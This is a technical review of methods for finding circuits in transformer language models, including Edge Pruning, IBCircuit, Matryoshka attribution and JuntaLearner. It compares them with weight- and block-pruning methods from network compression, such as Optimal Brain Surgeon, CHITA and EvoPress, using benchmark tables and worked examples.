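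### From masks to a circuit

A network with thousands of masks at 0.4 is not a circuit, so the search has to push the masks towards 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues do this with the hard concrete distribution, a random mask that often takes the values 0 and 1 exactly:

1. Give each edge a trainable number, $\log \alpha$.
2. At each training step, draw a random $u$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and compute its mask,
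$$s = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\Big), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big),$$
where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Run the masked network and measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
4. Add a penalty, $\lambda_1(t - r) + \lambda_2(t - r)^2$, where $r$ is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and $t$ is the target.
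5. Update every $\log\alpha$ to reduce the total. Update $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the opposite direction, so that the penalty grows while the circuit is too large.
6. Raise $t$ gradually from 0 to its final value.
7. After training, keep the edges whose masks exceed a threshold such as 0.5, and remove the rest.

With the paper's constants, an edge's mask is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws when $\log\alpha = 0$ and in about 92% when $\log\alpha = -4$.

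Bhaskar and colleagues found that training usually ends slightly below the target sparsity, so they advise setting the target above 1, even though no circuit can reach it. They also found that the search had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node. This mask multiplies the masks on all the node's outgoing edges, which lets the search remove many edges at once.

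The method needs more memory than ordinary pruning because each component receives a different blend of activations. The model therefore can't keep a single running sum and must store all earlier outputs separately.

### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

The table adds to the timings given earlier. All the circuits are for a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, and they leave out about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. Lower KL divergence is better.

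| Method | 200 examples: KL | Time | 400 examples: KL | Time | 100,000 examples: KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning barely slows down with more data because the number of training steps stays the same. At 100,000 examples it is four times as fast as EAP, but EAP gains nothing from the extra examples, so in practice one would run it on 200 and finish in 21 seconds. The advantage over ACDC is more solid, since Edge Pruning is about seven times as fast on the same 200 examples and much more faithful. It also matched an ACDC circuit that had 2.65 times as many edges.

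The gap was smaller on easier tasks. With a single IOI template, or on a task where the model only has to choose "he" or "she", Edge Pruning was competitive at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that local and first-order estimates are good enough for such simple tasks. Edge Pruning also has an advantage when methods are compared on KL divergence, because it trains on that quantity and EAP can't use it.

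They also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs, to find circuits for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained written instructions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, a circuit with 1,464 edges was 87.25% accurate, compared with 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Each gave the same answer as the full model only about 90% of the time, so the circuits and the model got some different questions wrong despite their similar accuracy.

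### A global search that moves locally

Edge Pruning adjusts the masks for all edges at once, but each step changes them only slightly. It can therefore end with a set of edges that no small change improves, even though a very different set would be better.

Suppose the output is the larger of $a$ and $b \times c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the masks on three edges. The loss is 1 minus the output, plus 0.1 times the sum of the masks. Keeping only the first edge gives a loss of 0.1, the lowest possible. If the search starts at $(a, b, c) = (0.5, 0.9, 0.9)$, $b \times c$ is 0.81, which is larger than $a$, so $a$ has no effect on the output and the penalty drives it to 0. The other two masks rise to 1, and the search stops with two edges and a loss of 0.2. If it starts at $(0.9, 0.5, 0.5)$, it finds the better circuit, which keeps only the first edge.

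Random masks can help a search escape such points, but don't guarantee it. There is little direct evidence about how often searches get stuck in real models. The trouble reaching high sparsity without node masks may be one sign. Chen and colleagues found that the initial masks decide which edge of an OR gate survives, but in that case either edge is equally good. Bhaskar and colleagues report that different random starts gave very similar sparsity and faithfulness. That makes very bad runs unlikely, but the runs could all fall short of the best circuit by a similar amount.

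Rounding the masks can introduce another error. Masks of 0.5 on both edges into an OR gate preserve its output, but rounding at a threshold of 0.5 keeps either both edges or neither. The hard concrete distribution makes intermediate mask values less common but doesn't rule them out.

### Noise in place of corrupted prompts

Learned masks are older than Edge Pruning. Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush introduced subnetwork probing in 2021. It trains one mask per node and penalises the probability that each mask is above zero. Bhaskar and colleagues left subnetwork probing out of their experiments because Conmy and colleagues had found that such methods did worse than ACDC.

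Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, train masks without corrupted prompts. Their method blends a component's activation $h_i$ with random noise:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

The noise $\epsilon_i$ comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the component's activations over the current batch. Training keeps the output close to the full model's while penalising the amount of information that gets through, a trade-off known as the information bottleneck. Afterwards, the components with the largest $\lambda_i$ form the circuit.

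Using noise avoids the need to design corrupted prompts for every task, but it also changes the search's target. A corrupted IOI prompt without a repeated name isolates the components that handle repetition. Noise removes everything that distinguishes a prompt from the rest of its batch, so the circuit may also include components that only carry the names forward.

For heads, IBCircuit recovered the manual IOI circuit better than subnetwork probing, ACDC or attribution patching, but did worse than ACDC on the greater-than task, especially for small circuits. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder because it has many correct answers. For edges, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks. It also beat EAP on IOI in GPT-2 XL, with circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges out of 2.2 million.

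### Cheap scores to narrow or start the search

Using attribution scores to remove unpromising edges first can speed up a mask search. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) runs EAP with a very low threshold, uses the scores of the surviving edges to set the initial masks, and then runs Edge Pruning.

On 200 IOI examples in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921, or 46% less time. The KL divergence was almost the same (0.188 against 0.190), and the logit difference was 3.42 against 3.48. EAP alone took 4 seconds and reached a logit difference of 3.13. The hybrid also kept all four S-inhibition heads, while EAP lost some of them at high sparsity.

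The first cut kept those heads because it was lenient. A stricter cut would save more time, but the later search can't restore edges that the cut removes. The same is true when EAP runs before ACDC. Gu and colleagues had not tuned the threshold for the first cut, and they tested only one task and one model.

A warm start uses the scores to initialize the masks, without deleting anything. Mondorf and colleagues tried this in their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, which is separate from the one by Nikankin and colleagues. They rank edges within each layer by the magnitude of their EAP-IG scores, turn the ranks into initial values of $\log\alpha$, and train for 1,000 steps. Masks have no sign, so they take signs either from the original scores or from the gradient of a metric with respect to each mask. Their best entry averages the resulting scores with those of three EAP variants.

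| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI: CPR | Qwen-2.5, IOI: CPR | Qwen-2.5, MCQA: CPR | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Warm-started Edge Pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Nearly all the gain from the warm start came from GPT-2 small. Averaging all four methods raised CPR in every case, but CMD did not improve. Mondorf and colleagues report no results for Edge Pruning from an ordinary start, so the table doesn't show how much the warm start itself contributed. A start based on single-edge scores could also lead the search to a local optimum that reflects errors in those scores.

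### One ranking for every circuit size

Edge Pruning trains towards one circuit size, but benchmarks test many. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a single ranking for all sizes. Each component has a score $s_i$, and each training step works like this:

1. Choose a budget $k$ at random, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Find the constant $c_k$ for which the masks $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$.
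3. Run the model with those masks, blending clean and corrupted activations as in Edge Pruning.
4. Update the scores to reduce the loss.

For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. Every mask rises with the budget, so the circuits are nested like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name. The budget fixes the sum of the masks, so there is no sparsity penalty to tune.

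If the scores start at zero, the first step gives every component the same mask. On average, the first update is a form of integrated gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path. Later steps measure gradients in networks that keep more of the higher-scoring components, so the method can correct its first estimate.

The objective is the average loss over all budgets, so a ranking can do better on it while giving a worse set at one size. Suppose $A$ alone scores 0.6, and so does any pair that contains it, while $B$ and $C$ score 0 separately and 1 together. Ranking $A$ first scores 0.6 at both sizes, while ranking $B$ and $C$ first scores 0 and then 1, an average of 0.5. The first ranking has the better average but misses the best pair. This may be rare in practice, since Arora and colleagues found that two older mask methods, trained separately at each size, also produced nearly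 nested sets. Training the older methods at many sizes took about 50 times as much compute and still gave worse results.

In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The loss explains part of this lead. Edge Pruning minimises KL divergence, which does not reward a circuit for exceeding the full model's logit difference. For MIB, Arora and colleagues maximise the logit difference, which has no upper limit. Their circuits' faithfulness averages 5.6 across circuit sizes, so they favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does.

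### Testing sampled subsets

A search can also draw complete subsets of components, test each one, and use the results to decide what to draw next. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) does this with PATCHES, an evolutionary search, on a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads data points and writes a formula that fits them. PATCHES searches for a separate circuit for each operation, such as producing "sin".

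1. Draw many candidate circuits, each a list with one number between 0 and 1 for every attention head and MLP.
2. Remove the components whose numbers are above 0.5, and run the model.
3. Give each circuit $C$ a cost,
$$F(C) = |C| + 100 \sum_i \max\big(0,\; T_i - S_i(C)\big),$$
where $S_i(C)$ is its score on metric $i$ and $T_i$ is the required score.
4. Shift the sampling distribution towards the circuits with the lowest costs, and repeat.
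5. Finish by trying to remove the remaining components one at a time.

The method needs no gradients, and it learns which components tend to go together. If removing both halves of a cancelling pair works but removing either half alone fails, later samples will more often remove both. But the penalty for missing a required score is finite. Falling 0.01 short is penalized as much as including one extra component, so the search may accept a circuit that narrowly misses the score if it has a few fewer components.

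Van Breda and Acar compared PATCHES with iterative patching, a greedy search that sweeps back and forth through the layers and removes whatever seems unnecessary. PATCHES generally found smaller circuits. Two of the greedy circuits failed on new equations, but the corresponding PATCHES circuits passed.

Of the 28 circuits that PATCHES found, 13 met all three criteria: the circuit worked alone, the model failed without it, and every component was necessary. The type of patching caused many of the failures. In some cases, the model still gave the correct answer when every component was patched, so no circuit could meet the second criterion. The circuits also included 40–78% of the model's components, so they were only relatively small. The sampling distribution tracks how every pair of components varies together, which would require about a billion entries if the components were the edges of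 GPT-2 small.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, use sampling for a different purpose, to explain the answer to a single prompt. With only one prompt, there is no averaging to dilute edges that score highly by accident. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG recovered about 65% of performance on IOI with one circuit for the whole task, but less than 50% with a separate circuit for each prompt. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of 386,713 edges to beat a random selection. Using more integration steps did not help.

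Scores from a paraphrase of a prompt sometimes gave a good circuit for the original prompt even when the original's own scores did not. The best-of-$N$ method therefore generates $N$ candidate circuits and keeps the best. On average, the circuits it found had 1.3% of the edges and recovered about 60% of performance on a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. This suggests that one-shot scoring had missed small circuits. But with only one question to match, some candidates may do well by chance, and a larger $N$ makes that more likely.

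Their measure of performance also differs from ordinary faithfulness. They divide the gap between the circuit's and the model's scores by the gap between the model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, subtract the result from 1, and replace any negative value with 0. On one question, the model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. Ordinary faithfulness was 2.15, but the new measure was 0 because the circuit's score was further from the model's than the corrupted run's was.

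### Set effects and pinned witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, combine sampling with gradients in a method called JuntaLearner. It ranks attention heads by the effect of patching sets of them together. To measure the noising effect of a set, it gives every head in the set its corrupted activation at once. If a name mover and its backup are both in the set, the backup can't compensate for the name mover.

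Backup heads outside the set can still compensate. To prevent this, the method can pin some later heads, called witnesses, to their clean activations. The idea comes from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. We rarely know which heads to pin, so the method averages over random choices of sets and witnesses to get the witness-integrated set effect.

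For IOI in GPT-2 small, plain noising gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With witnesses, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. These results are hard to reconcile with *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a June 2026 paper with the same first author, in which noising ranked some backups, such as head 9.0, too low.

*Slaying the Hydra* compares the name movers and the backups as groups, while the June paper ranks heads individually. Their corrupted prompts also differ. *Slaying the Hydra* changes only the second "John" to a third name, so "Mary" and "John" both still appear. The June paper replaced all three names, so a patched name mover could no longer copy either name.

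The two findings are also partly compatible, because noising can rank a backup too low and still put it above a name mover. In the June data, noising understated the name movers even more than the backups, and name mover 9.6 ranked below head 9.0. Neither study tested both setups on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

### How JuntaLearner trains

Each head has a trainable number $\theta_i$, which starts at 0. A larger number makes the head more likely to be drawn.

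1. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every $\theta_i$, and take the $k$ heads with the highest totals. Draw several sets this way.
2. For each set, choose witnesses at random from the later heads, if the settings call for any.
3. Patch each set on the same batch of prompt pairs, and measure its effect.
4. Update the $\theta_i$ so that sets with large effects become more likely.
5. When the leading heads stop changing, or the step limit runs out, reduce $k$.

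Gumbel noise makes the choice random but favors heads with higher $\theta$. If one head's $\theta$ is higher than another's by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, it is four times as likely as the other to be chosen first. The heads in a set are fully patched, so the measured effects are exact. The updates are approximate because they use a straight-through gradient, which treats the all-or-nothing choice as if it were smooth.

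The default set sizes for GPT-2 small are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets can reveal joint effects, and small ones help separate the heads responsible from those drawn with them by chance. Finding joint effects would be slow without training, because a random set of 20 of the 144 heads contains any particular pair less than 2% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sizes range from 142 down to 7, so training never tests a head alone.

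For the final ranking, Vaidyanathan and colleagues add up the gradients recorded during training, after limiting the influence of any single step. They do not rank heads by $\theta$ directly because the optimiser rescales each update, so a head with a small but steady effect can end up level with one that has a much larger effect.

### A near tie with exact patching

JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The main measure, called kill, is the damage from patching the circuit as a share of the damage from patching every head. A second measure, net, is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The scores are averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to small circuits, and values above 1 are counted as 1.

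| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default settings for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads, by sign | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact noising of single heads, by magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, by sign | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, by magnitude | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
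| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With default settings, JuntaLearner is only 0.01 ahead of exact patching on kill. Ranking the exact scores by sign instead of magnitude changes kill by 0.08, because ranking by magnitude puts heads that hurt performance near the top, and patching those heads improves performance. On this measure, the sign of the scores mattered far more than whether the method tested sets of heads or single heads.

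Even the lead of 0.01 may be overstated, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose each model's default settings by their median score on the same tasks. They also chose the best settings for each task and measure by the score in the table.

Interactions between heads can be large and still leave most of the important heads near the top of a ranking, so the tie does not show that interactions are small. In IOI, for example, noising single heads finds the induction and S-inhibition heads. Noisy sampling may also cancel some of what JuntaLearner gains by testing sets. A statistical model fitted to JuntaLearner's training runs predicted better scores for shrinking sets than for single heads on all three measures and all three models, but each difference was between 0.4 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is weak evidence that sets are better.

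Witnesses did not affect the default results, because none of the three default settings pins any. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. One likely reason is that every head outside the circuit can respond freely in the kill test, so training with those heads pinned doesn't match the test conditions. Witnesses may give a better account of which head normally produces the behaviour without showing which heads to remove to stop it.

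JuntaLearner and Matryoshka attribution also differ in what they patch during training. JuntaLearner patches the chosen heads and measures how much this damages the model's behavior, while Matryoshka attribution patches everything else and measures how much of the behavior remains. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with default settings did better on kill in 12 and on net in 13, but Matryoshka attribution did better on faithfulness in 8. On the 12 combinations in MIB, the average CMD was about 0.24 for an untuned JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution, whose circuits overshoot the full model's performance.

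JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it trained in 14–16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. Exact patching takes longer as the number of heads grows, whereas JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts. On the two smaller models, exact patching took seconds to minutes, and JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower.

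## Evidence from pruning networks for compression

JuntaLearner nearly tied with exact patching, so it is unclear when testing sets of components is worth the effort. Researchers who compress networks have worked on this question for longer. They have studied which parts to delete since at least the 1980s, and they can measure the result directly by running the remaining network.

Compression methods prune networks to save memory and computation. They set weights to zero or remove whole blocks, without using a corrupted prompt, and often adjust or retrain the remaining weights afterwards. Researchers evaluate the pruned network on general performance rather than one behaviour, usually by accuracy for image networks and often by perplexity for language models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among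 ten equally likely words.

### The cost of removing a set of weights

Let $w$ be the trained weights and $\delta$ a small change to them. The loss after the change is approximately

$$L(w + \delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient $\nabla L$ is zero and only the last term remains. Deleting the weights in a set $S$ means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$ for each of them and $\delta_i = 0$ for the rest, so the loss rises by about

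$$\Delta L(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii}\, w_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{\substack{i, j \in S \\ i < j}} H_{ij}\, w_i w_j.$$

The first sum comes from the diagonal of $H$ and gives each weight its own score. The second comes from the off-diagonal entries and contains one interaction term for each pair of weights. The estimate leaves out interactions among three or more weights.

For example, suppose three weights, 2, 3 and −4, each multiply an input that is always 1, and the output is their sum, which is 1. The loss is half the squared change in that output. Every entry of $H$ is then 1, and the estimate is exact. The separate scores are 2, 4.5 and 8.

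| Weights removed | Separate scores | Interaction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 + 4.5 | +6 | 12.5 |
| 2 and −4 | 2 + 8 | −8 | 2 |
| 3 and −4 | 4.5 + 8 | −12 | 0.5 |

Removing the pair with the lowest individual scores raises the loss the most, while removing the pair with the highest scores raises it the least, because 3 and −4 nearly cancel. A greedy search that remeasures after each deletion does better than one-shot scoring but still misses the best pair. It deletes the 2 first, then the −4, and ends with a loss of 2.

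### From single weights to swaps

Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1989, uses only the diagonal scores. In 1992, Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon used the whole matrix, but mainly to adjust the weights that remain. It deletes the weight with the smallest

$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

which is the rise in loss after the other weights have shifted to compensate, and then repeats. Adjustment can matter more than selection. In the example, any pair can be removed at no cost if the surviving weight changes to 1.

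Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, instead look for the set of a given size that minimises the whole estimate, including the pair terms. An exact solver would need a variable for every pair of weights, so they use a local search:

1. Divide the weights at random into groups and prune the smallest in each group. Do this several times, and keep the set with the lowest loss on a sample of training data.
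2. Look for a pruned weight and a kept weight whose exchange would lower the estimated loss by more than a small margin.
3. Make a batch of such swaps and measure the sample loss.
4. Repeat for up to 50 rounds, and return the set with the lowest measured loss.

In the example, one swap is enough to get from the worst pair to the best.

The next table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of different ways of selecting weights to prune, without adjusting the remaining weights. WoodFisher, a 2020 descendant of Optimal Brain Surgeon, scores weights individually.

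| Network (accuracy before pruning) | Weights removed | Smallest weights | WoodFisher selection | Swap search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPNet (94.0) | 80% | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| MLPNet | 95% | 83.6 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| MLPNet | 98% | 32.3 | 34.6 | 66.6 |
| ResNet20 (91.4) | 80% | 54.0 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| CIFARNet (79.8) | 90% | 49.9 | 52.7 | 62.1 |
| MobileNet (72.0) | 60% | 41.9 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

Accounting for pairs made little difference until most of the weights were gone, and it did not help on MobileNet, the largest of the four networks.

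On MobileNet, the full method's large gain over WoodFisher came from adjusting the remaining weights. With 70% of the weights removed, the full method reached 55.1% accuracy, compared with 29.4% for WoodFisher. When Yu and colleagues applied the same adjustment to WoodFisher's selection, accuracy rose to 56.1%, and when they simply removed the smallest weights and then adjusted the rest, it reached 55.5%. On ResNet20 with 80% of the weights removed, adjustment lowered the swap search's accuracy from 61.3% to 51.3%. Yu and colleagues suspect that at very high sparsity the adjustment changes the few remaining weights too much for the second-order estimate to hold.

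### Refreshing the estimate

Benbaki, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast as CHITA*, made this kind of search much faster. They estimate $H$ from the gradients on up to about 1,000 training examples:

$$H \approx \frac{1}{n} A^\top A,$$

where each row of $A$ is the gradient for one example. For MobileNet's 4.2 million weights, $H$ has about 18 trillion entries, but $A$ has only 4.2 billion with 1,000 examples. CHITA never computes $H$. It takes a gradient step on the estimated loss, keeps the $k$ largest weights, sets the others to zero, and repeats. It can remove 80% of the weights from a network of this size in under a minute, while the method of Yu and colleagues takes hours.

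A second version, CHITA++, prunes in stages. After each stage it recalculates the gradients at the current weights, so the estimate describes the partly pruned network. The table gives accuracy after pruning and adjustment, with no ordinary retraining.

| Network | Weights removed | WoodFisher | Swap search | CHITA | CHITA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPNet | 98% | 38.3 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 90.7 |
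| ResNet20 | 80% | 62.6 | 51.3 | 57.9 | 88.7 |
| ResNet20 | 90% | 11.5 | 13.7 | 15.6 | 79.3 |
| MobileNet | 70% | 29.4 | 55.1 | 59.4 | 66.4 |

With 90% of ResNet20's weights removed, none of the three methods that used a single estimate reached an accuracy far above the 10% expected from guessing. Updating the estimate made the network usable again, so the main problem in this case was the scores rather than the search.

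Some of the gain may come from repeatedly adjusting the weights. After CHITA++ removed half of MLPNet's weights, the network reached 96.0% accuracy, two percentage points above the unpruned network, so the pruning stages probably act partly as extra training.

### Removing blocks from language models

Deleting whole transformer blocks (each an attention layer and the MLP layer after it) is closer to circuit discovery, because there are few enough blocks to measure each candidate directly. Most methods score each block separately and remove the lowest-scoring ones. This assumes that removing a set of blocks with a lower total score does less damage, and in particular that removing additional blocks never helps.

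*EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in Llama-3-8B. Removing one set of blocks raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.54 to 188.01, but removing the same blocks and several more raised it only to 24.39. Perplexity was also lower with the larger set removed on the two other text collections tested. Similarly, on IOI, patching every head did less damage than patching only the circuit.

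They also removed random sets of blocks and compared the damage with the blocks' separate scores. The average perplexity from removing each block alone predicted the damage from removing two, four or six of the model's 32 blocks well, though less reliably as the number rose. Scores based on how much a block changes the activations, which take less compute to calculate, became much less reliable between eight and twelve blocks.

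EvoPress therefore measures whole sets. For block removal it treats attention and MLP layers as separate units and works like this:

1. Draw about 32 random sets of the required size, and keep the one whose removal changes the model's predictions least, measured by KL divergence.
2. Make 32 variants of the current set. Each one restores a removed layer and removes another of the same type, or makes two or three such swaps.
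3. Test the variants on about 2,000 tokens, then compare the best two with the current set on about 33,000.
4. Keep the best of the three, and repeat.

This is an evolutionary search with a population of one. Like a greedy search, it always moves to a candidate that looks better, but it can reverse earlier choices.

To test EvoPress, Sieberling and colleagues measured all 8,008 ways to remove six of the 16 pairs of neighbouring blocks in Llama-3-8B. The search found the best one after 56 evaluations. They also prove that it finds the optimum in an expected $O(k(n-k)/\lambda)$ rounds, where $k$ is the number of units to remove, $n$ the total number and $\lambda$ the number of variants per round. But the proof assumes that the units' effects add up, in which case sorting the units by score would also find the optimum. The evidence that the search works when units interact is therefore experimental.

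The table shows the WikiText-2 perplexity of Llama-2-7B, which is about 5 before pruning. Shortened Llama measures the perplexity with each block removed on its own, then uses those measurements to choose all the blocks to delete at once. SLEB deletes blocks greedily, one at a time, and remeasures the remaining blocks after each deletion.

| Share removed | Shortened Llama | SLEB | EvoPress |
|---|---|---|---|
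| 12.5% | 7.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 13.9 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 37.5% | 35.4 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| 50% | 145.8 | 117.2 | 47.2 |
| Time on one RTX 4090 GPU | 8 min | 70–184 min | 31–58 min |

At pruning levels up to 37.5%, remeasuring gave most of the improvement over one-shot scoring. At 25%, SLEB was slightly better than EvoPress on one text collection and slightly worse on the other two. EvoPress's evolutionary search was far better only at 50%.

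Some of that lead may come from the smaller units EvoPress removes. When Sieberling and colleagues restricted EvoPress to removing whole blocks from Mistral-7B, the model's perplexity with 50% removed rose from 62 to 109. But BlockPruner, a greedy method that also treats attention and MLP layers separately, gave a perplexity of 97 on Llama-2-7B with 48.9% removed, about twice EvoPress's 47. The search itself therefore seems to account for part of the difference.

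EvoPress can also decide how heavily to compress each layer. With 70% of the weights removed from Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 85.8 when every layer lost the same share, 48.1 when OWL, a scoring method, set the shares, and 28.8 when EvoPress set them. With 50% removed, the three results were 8.1, 8.1 and 7.6, so here too the choice of method mattered most under heavy compression. The search takes five to six hours for a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090 GPU, or little more than an hour in a lighter version. Sixteen runs of the lighter version from different random seeds gave very similar results, so poor local optima do not seem to be a major problem for this task.

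### Better optimisation of the wrong quantity

In two cases from language-model compression, a better search gave worse results. The first is in quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Sieberling and colleagues used dynamic programming to allocate bits so that the total error across layers was as small as possible. At an average of 3 bits, this near-exact solution gave Llama-3-8B a perplexity of 29.0, compared with 12.2 when every layer got 3 bits. EvoPress, which measured the whole model, reached 7.5. Dynamic programming also had worse perplexity than equal allocation on the other two models they tested, although it slightly improved Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five standard tasks.

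The other case comes from Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe*. Common methods prune a language model one layer at a time and try to keep each layer's output unchanged. For one row of weights $w$ with inputs $X$, the squared change in output is exactly quadratic, so the earlier formula applies with $H = 2XX^\top$. The popular method Wanda ranks weights by

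$$|w_q|\,\|X_q\|,$$

where $X_q$ lists the values of input $q$ over the sample text. This gives the same order as the diagonal scores, so Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage applied to a single layer.

Roux and colleagues' method, SparseFW, includes the interactions. It lets each weight's mask take any value between 0 and 1. It repeatedly finds the best all-or-nothing mask under the current gradient and moves the current mask part of the way towards it, then rounds the values to 0 or 1. SparseFW cut the error within a layer by up to 70% or up to 80% compared with Wanda; the paper gives both figures.

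When the search could prune any weight, however, the whole model consistently had worse perplexity than with the greedy methods. The best results came from protecting 90% of the weights that Wanda scored highest and searching only over the rest. Roux and colleagues think the likely cause is a mismatch between the error in each layer and the performance of the whole model. Integer programming for circuits had a milder version of this problem, since it raised total scores but hardly improved faithfulness.

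Other recent methods account for interactions without solving the full problem:

- *SparseSwaps* (2025) starts from the mask of any other method and improves it by swapping weights, using the exact squared error for each row.
- *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) stays greedy but recalculates each unit's cost given the units already chosen. The paper judges a direct solution of the quadratic program too expensive for large models.
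- *GRASPrune* (2026) learns scores for all units while enforcing the size budget at every step, instead of learning scores first and selecting once.

### Where greedy selection does well

In *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020) give a strong guarantee for greedy search in networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of their neurons' outputs. Their search starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the loss most. It can pick the same neuron more than once, which has the same effect as increasing that neuron's output weight (*How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?*, 2021).

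After $n$ picks, the loss exceeds that of the best weighted average of all the neurons by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. If the original network is large enough to fit the training data even after small changes to the labels, the loss itself falls as $1/n^2$.

A small example shows why the rate is faster. Suppose one neuron always outputs 0, another always outputs 1, and the target is 0.4. The search picks 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which average exactly 0.4. Each pick corrects the error left by the earlier ones, so the total error stays within a fixed bound. The average error is this total divided by the number of picks $n$, so it shrinks as $1/n$, and the squared loss shrinks as $1/n^2$.

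The guarantee holds without submodularity, which Ye and colleagues note is missing here, but it depends on averaging and repeated picks, which circuit searches do not allow. Neurons in a single hidden layer also do not feed into one another, so there is no equivalent of an S-inhibition head that is useless without an induction head. Even in these networks, greedily deleting neurons from the full network has no similar guarantee.

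For deeper networks, Ye and colleagues apply the search layer by layer, then fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights further. They reduced MobileNetV2 from 314 million to 220 million operations per image. The pruned network had 71.6% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the full network and 71.4% for the best earlier method at a similar size.

Retraining can make the choice of selection rule matter very little. Benbaki and colleagues alternated pruning with training on ResNet50, which has 77.0% accuracy before pruning, and compared their results with published figures for other methods.

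| Weights removed | Smallest weights | WoodFisher | CHITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.2 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| 95% | 71.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| 98% | 64.3 | 65.6 | 69.8 |

When 90% of the weights were removed, choosing the smallest ones did as well as the more elaborate methods. At 98%, too few weights were left for training to make up for a poor choice of which to remove.
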